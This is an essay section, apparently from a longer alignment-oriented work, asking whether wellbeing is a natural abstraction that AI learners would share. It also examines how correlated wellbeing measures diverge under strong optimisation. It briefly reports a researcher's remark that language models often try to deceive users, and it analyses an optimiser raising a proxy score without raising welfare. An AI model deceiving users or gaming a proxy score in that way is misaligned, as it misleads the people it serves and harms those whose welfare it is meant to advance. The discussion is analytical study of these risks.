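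### Temperature and the shape of a dolphin

A natural abstraction is a summary that a very wide range of learners would find useful because of how the world is structured. The idea comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything relevant to what happens far away; people use these summaries in everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same ones. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful, such as its shape and how it rotates, are enough to predict how it affects the rest of the car.

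Temperature is the standard example of a concept that different learners would share. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet we can predict nearly everything about how it will affect the things around it from its temperature and pressure. Any learner that had to predict the behaviour of gases would do better by tracking temperature, whatever the learner was made of.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed a more modest idea in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). A convergent abstraction is a concept that different learners come to share because they face similar data and pressures. If the data or the pressures change, they may stop sharing it. Similarly, sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) look alike despite having very different ancestors, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Life in the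 sea does not always lead to this shape, since squid also hunt there but have no backbone and look nothing like a shark.

Both hypotheses predict that similar learners will have similar concepts, so finding a shared concept among them does not show which hypothesis is right. If welfare is a natural abstraction, an AI system with a new design and far greater abilities should still have the concept, but if it is only convergent, the system's concept could drift away from ours. Kulveit raises this worry about the concept of goodness in Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people admire for its character. The model's concept might agree with ours in a great many cases and still fail when the stakes are high.

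### The argument in four steps

The inference from wellbeing measures to a concept that all learners would share can be set out like this:

1. Separate measures of wellbeing agree.
2. The best explanation is that they all reflect one real structure in human lives.
3. Any capable learner that studied humans would represent that structure.
4. That structure is welfare, and not merely something correlated with welfare.

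All four have to be true for the argument to hold. Someone who gave each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

### How much agreement the argument needs

The best support for the first step comes from measures that have little in common, such as people's ratings of their own wellbeing and their friends' ratings of it. A critic could accept this but object that most of the measures overlap heavily, since four questionnaires provide only about as much evidence as two independent measures.

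Two independent measures are enough to show that something is shared, but they leave uncertain how much. The poor agreement between country rankings matters less, because rankings depend on average levels, while a learner would more likely notice which features of a life occur together within a population. But answers about flourishing are much less closely correlated in Egypt than in Hong Kong, so a learner that saw only Egyptian answers would have less reason to combine them into a single concept.

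### One structure or parts that support one another

A single structure would explain why pleasant feeling, satisfaction and a sense of purpose rise and fall together, but a factor may only summarize the answers. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 passage in which the statistician Brian Everitt argues that "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

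The parts of a good life could also correlate without any common cause, simply because they support one another. Suppose that friendship and good mood each depend partly on the other and partly on luck, and that the two kinds of luck are unrelated. If a one-unit rise in either raises the other by *b* units, then

correlation = 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*²)

When *b* is 0.4, the correlation is about 0.69. This is as high as many of the correlations between wellbeing scales, even though friendship and mood have no common cause and only affect each other.

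This matters less for an argument about learners than it seems, because a summary can be useful without being a single cause. Temperature, for example, is a summary of how molecules move, and it is still real. The philosopher Michael Bishop has even argued, in *The Good Life* (2015), that wellbeing consists in being part of a network of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes that keep one another going.

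The more serious difficulty is that wellbeing is a much rougher summary than temperature. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical test for when two agents who make the same predictions can be sure of translating each other's concepts. The concept must screen off the observations from one another, meaning that once an agent knows the concept, one observation gives no further information about the next. The agent must also be able to work out the concept from different parts of the observations. Temperature meets both conditions well. In a sealed box of gas at equilibrium, two distant samples give information about each other only through properties such as temperature, and a thermometer in either will give the same reading.

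The same test applies to Margolis and colleagues' five measures, whose correlations with one another average about 0.65 after correction for unreliability. If one factor produced these correlations, a single measure would share about 65% of its variance with the factor, the average of four measures 88%, and the average of all five 90%. A learner could therefore leave out any one measure and still recover the factor quite well, but could not rely on one measure alone. A single factor does less well at screening off individual questions from each other. The two questions about money worries, for instance, remain closely linked even among people who give the same answers to the other flourishing questions. A learner could therefore use one number for how a life is going, but would make better predictions with several.

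### What an observer without human feelings would find

An observer that had never felt pain or pleasure and could not understand speech could still see where people go and what they do, and measure what happens inside their bodies. If its only task were to predict what happens next, it would keep whichever of the several available summaries improved its predictions, without setting out to find wellbeing.

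| Summary | What it would help to predict | Someone it would misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Who will die, do heavy work or have children | A fit widower who has stopped seeing his friends |
| Preference | What people will choose next | A father who goes hungry so that his child can eat |
| Reward | Which actions people will repeat | A gambler who is losing his house |
| Wellbeing as a whole | Who will sleep badly, fall ill, leave a job or withdraw from others | The contented woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful |

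An observer would probably learn the concept of health early, because health shows in the body and a similar summary works for horses and fish. Reward would also be useful for other species, since rats and pigeons learn from it. Preference would be the best guide to what a person will do in the next few minutes. But it covers everything people want, including what they want for others, so the observer could not learn from it what is good for the person who chooses.

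The observer would form a concept of wellbeing as a whole only if the other three left something out. There is some reason to think they would. When a man's marriage goes wrong, he may sleep badly, drink more, work carelessly and avoid his friends, so each of these changes helps to predict the others. A single number for how things are going with him would be a simple way to use that information. Kaiser and Oswald found that people's own ratings help to predict what they do next, but the observer would have to construct its number from sleep, posture and company.

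Scientists who study animal welfare are in something like the observer's position, because they cannot ask animals how satisfied they are. They have not settled on one concept. In 1997 the animal scientist David Fraser and his colleagues described three competing ideas: that animals should feel well, that they should be healthy and function well, and that they should be able to live naturally. These resemble the theories that divide philosophers. The resemblance might mean that the same few ideas occur to anyone who studies how lives go, but animal scientists are human and may have started with those ideas.

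The observer's aims would also affect what it noticed. An observer that traded with people would gain most from tracking their preferences, while one that bred them for labour would track their strength and fertility. If it came from a society like an ant colony, it might judge how well households were doing and hardly consider individuals. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally against the claim that different systems would converge on the same summaries.

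A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends natural abstraction on the grounds that some pressures are nearly universal, since every learner benefits from predicting well and none has unlimited time or memory. But the commenter adds that if learners had to share further pressures, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting. The commenter also guesses that human goodness is not a natural abstraction, but allows that it might be one for a system whose task is to predict humans. This seems about right for welfare too. An observer that studied people for long enough would very probably represent health, preference and reward. It might well also have a rough overall measure of how someone is doing, but the boundaries of that measure might not match those of our concept.

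### What a learner trained on human text would find

To predict human text, a language model has to represent how people use the word "wellbeing", so it does not have to infer the concept from sleep and posture. Kulveit expects learners that study Earth or train on human data to share many more concepts with us, such as money, smiles and promises, than aliens elsewhere would.

There is growing evidence that artificial learners resemble one another internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they treat as similar. It suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could use another's representations directly. In a typical trial, a model had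 to complete "The capital of Germany is". The researchers replaced its internal state at "Germany", a long list of numbers, with another model's state at "France", rotated and rescaled to fit, and the first model answered "Paris".

Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate for such swaps was 41%. It was 55% when the researchers used the model's own state for "France", so translating between models lowered the success rate by only about a quarter.

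This is strong evidence of a shared format for facts, but weaker evidence about wellbeing. Nearly every text names the same capital for Germany, whereas people dispute what makes a life good. The models also learned from overlapping collections of human text, so their agreement is like that between a questionnaire and its translations. A similar experiment could swap the state for a flourishing person with the state for a miserable one, and check whether the model changes its predictions about that person's sleep, work and friendships. The results would be more informative if one of the models had learned only from video or medical records.

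Learners with different kinds of data can converge on the same representation, at least under some conditions. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each learns by matching two observations of the same scene. Language models instead learn from parts of a single document, and their representations come to resemble those of vision models only when the language models are very large. With the same text, learning from matched observations took 42 times fewer training samples to reach the same resemblance.

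The theorem shows that a shared world can force different learners into the same representation, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. But the result also depends on how they learn, which fits Kulveit's comparison with sharks and dolphins. It is unclear what would count as two observations of the same welfare, in the way that a photograph and a caption can be two observations of the same scene. A person's own account and a friend's might qualify, but they often disagree.

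Researchers also dispute how far the convergence goes. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a team at the university examined what the similarity scores behind the 2024 claim meant and found a more complex picture. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default in vision but lists four gaps between the brain's representations and those of artificial networks. Vision should be an easy case, since researchers can show brains and networks the same pictures.

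### Whether the shared structure is welfare

Even if every capable learner represented one overall factor in human lives, hedonists could say that the factor is valuable as a sign of pleasure, and Aristotelians that it is valuable as a sign of people functioning well. A learner might predict perfectly what each camp would say about the sitcom enthusiast and the self-flagellating monk without having settled which camp is right. It would have the concept of wellbeing as a good philosophy student does, by knowing how people use the word and what they disagree about.

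One reason to identify the factor with welfare comes from how words get their meaning. When people talked about water, they were talking about H₂O, long before they knew any chemistry. "Wellbeing" might similarly refer to whatever structure underlies the ordinary cases in which people say that someone is doing well. On this view, a learner that found the structure would have found welfare, even if it had never heard the word.

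The comparison with water fails when people disagree. Chemists can test whether a strange liquid is water, but a hedonist and a life satisfaction theorist could not find out which of them is right by measuring the monk further, because they already agree about how he feels and what he thinks of his life. They disagree about what there is reason to want for him, and they cannot settle that by identifying a factor that predicts behaviour.

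A defender of the argument can make a weaker claim. According to AISafety.info, no specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is likely to be a natural abstraction, but some of the things that go into human values may be. Learners might all have concepts of pain, friendship and health without combining them as we do. This would hardly matter in most lives, because on any sensible way of combining those goods, someone who is healthy, cheerful and loved is doing better than someone ill, wretched and alone.

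### Having the concept and caring about it

A learner can have the right concept of welfare and still do nothing to help anyone. A torturer, for example, has to know what hurts, and a swindler has to know what his victims hope for. A commenter on Kulveit's essay distinguishes concepts, which determine how people sort the world, from instincts, which determine what they are motivated to do. People have the concepts of pure egoism and pure altruism, although hardly anyone is wholly selfish or selfless.

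The concept could still make an AI system easier to direct. AISafety.info suggests that if a system represented the right concept in a simple way, designers might be able to find it and build a goal from it. Designers can already change a language model's behavior by altering its internal states, a technique called activation steering. But building the goal could go wrong even if the system understood welfare perfectly.

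Two AI researchers, David Dalrymple (davidad) and Gabriel Alfour, debated a similar question in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, though about what it is to be good rather than what is good for a person. Dalrymple thinks that language models grasped the natural abstraction of goodness sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He accepts that they still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. Alfour thinks that neither humans nor models have found such an abstraction, and that human morals work well only close to ordinary experience.

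Dalrymple says that his confidence came back over the previous year because he talked to language models. This is weak evidence because, as he points out, models adapt to the person they are talking to. Alfour's remark about ordinary experience can be tested on measures of wellbeing, because statistics predicts where those measures should start to disagree.

### Where the measures come apart

Tall men tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest men in the world are not the best players. Gregory Lewis explained why in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). When two qualities are imperfectly correlated, a graph of people's scores on both looks like a tilted oval, and the person furthest to the right is seldom the one at the top. The best players also need skill and speed, and few of the tallest men are as exceptional in these as they are in height.

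In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander applied the idea that correlated measures diverge at their extremes to happiness and morality. Pleasant feelings and life satisfaction go together often enough for people to call both "happiness", but the countries that do best on one are not those that do best on the other. He compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split, ending at opposite sides of the map, because the choice of theory makes little difference in ordinary life but leads to very different conclusions in extreme cases.

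If two sets of scores are normally distributed, and each is expressed in standard deviations from its average, then

expected score on the second measure = correlation × score on the first

The correlation between hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction was 0.79 after correction for unreliability, so a life 3 standard deviations above average on one is expected to be about 2.4 above average on the other. For hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia, the correlation was 0.50 after the most pessimistic adjustment for people's wish to look good, so the same life is expected to be only 1.5 standard deviations above average on the second measure. The next table also shows how often the second score would match the first.

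| Correlation | Score on the first measure | Expected score on the second | Chance that the second is above average | Chance that the second is at least as high as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.79 | 3 | 2.4 | over 99% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.5 | 96% | 4% |

Choosing people by one measure is fairly safe. Nearly everyone with an exceptionally pleasant life would also score above average on satisfaction and eudaimonia, though few would be equally exceptional on those measures.

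These figures describe choosing among lives that people already lead. Strong optimisation, which means searching hard for whatever pushes a score highest, can do much worse because it creates lives of a new kind. Suppose that a score correlates at 0.79 with welfare, and that everything else affecting it is unrelated to welfare. In standard deviations,

score = 0.79 × welfare + 0.61 × everything else

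Among existing people who score 3, welfare averages about 2.4 and everything else that affects the score averages about 1.8. But a system told to raise the score would search for the easiest way. If a drug could raise everything else to 4.9, the score would reach 3 with welfare no better than average. If the drug also cost people their friends and left their welfare 1 standard deviation below average, raising everything else to about 6.2 would still produce a score of 3. Data from ordinary lives would not reveal this problem, because nobody in the data lived like that.

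Scores may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. If typing errors occasionally add three zeros to someone's income, most of the highest incomes in the file will be errors. If some source of high wellbeing scores similarly produces occasional extreme values, then even when selecting among existing people, most of the very highest scores will come from that source.

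Kulveit describes the same kind of failure in programs that classify images. These programs agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a tiny change designed to cause an error can make them label a picture of an apple as a toaster, even though people still see an apple. Their concept of an apple matched ours only on images like those they were trained on.

An advocate of a shared concept can reply that a capable learner would track what the measures have in common rather than any one of them. This helps. If five measures correlate at 0.65, a life chosen for scoring 3 standard deviations above the mean on one of them has an expected score of about 2.0 on each of the others. A life chosen for being equally exceptional on the average of all five has an expected score of about 2.5 on each. Raising the average by a trick is also harder, because the trick has to work on every measure. A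 similar approach worked for images. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes that caused misclassification began to make sense to people. For example, changing the classification from elephant to dinosaur required making the picture green and spiky.

But a trick that works on people's beliefs, as the experience machine does, could still raise all five scores, because people supply all of them. A learner would detect the problem only if it also used evidence that doesn't depend on those beliefs, such as records showing that people with excellent scores had no visitors. In ordinary lives, pleasure and company mostly occur together, which is partly why a learner can treat wellbeing as one thing. When someone has one without the other, the shared factor no longer gives a clear measure of their wellbeing, and the learner would have to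 decide how much each matters.
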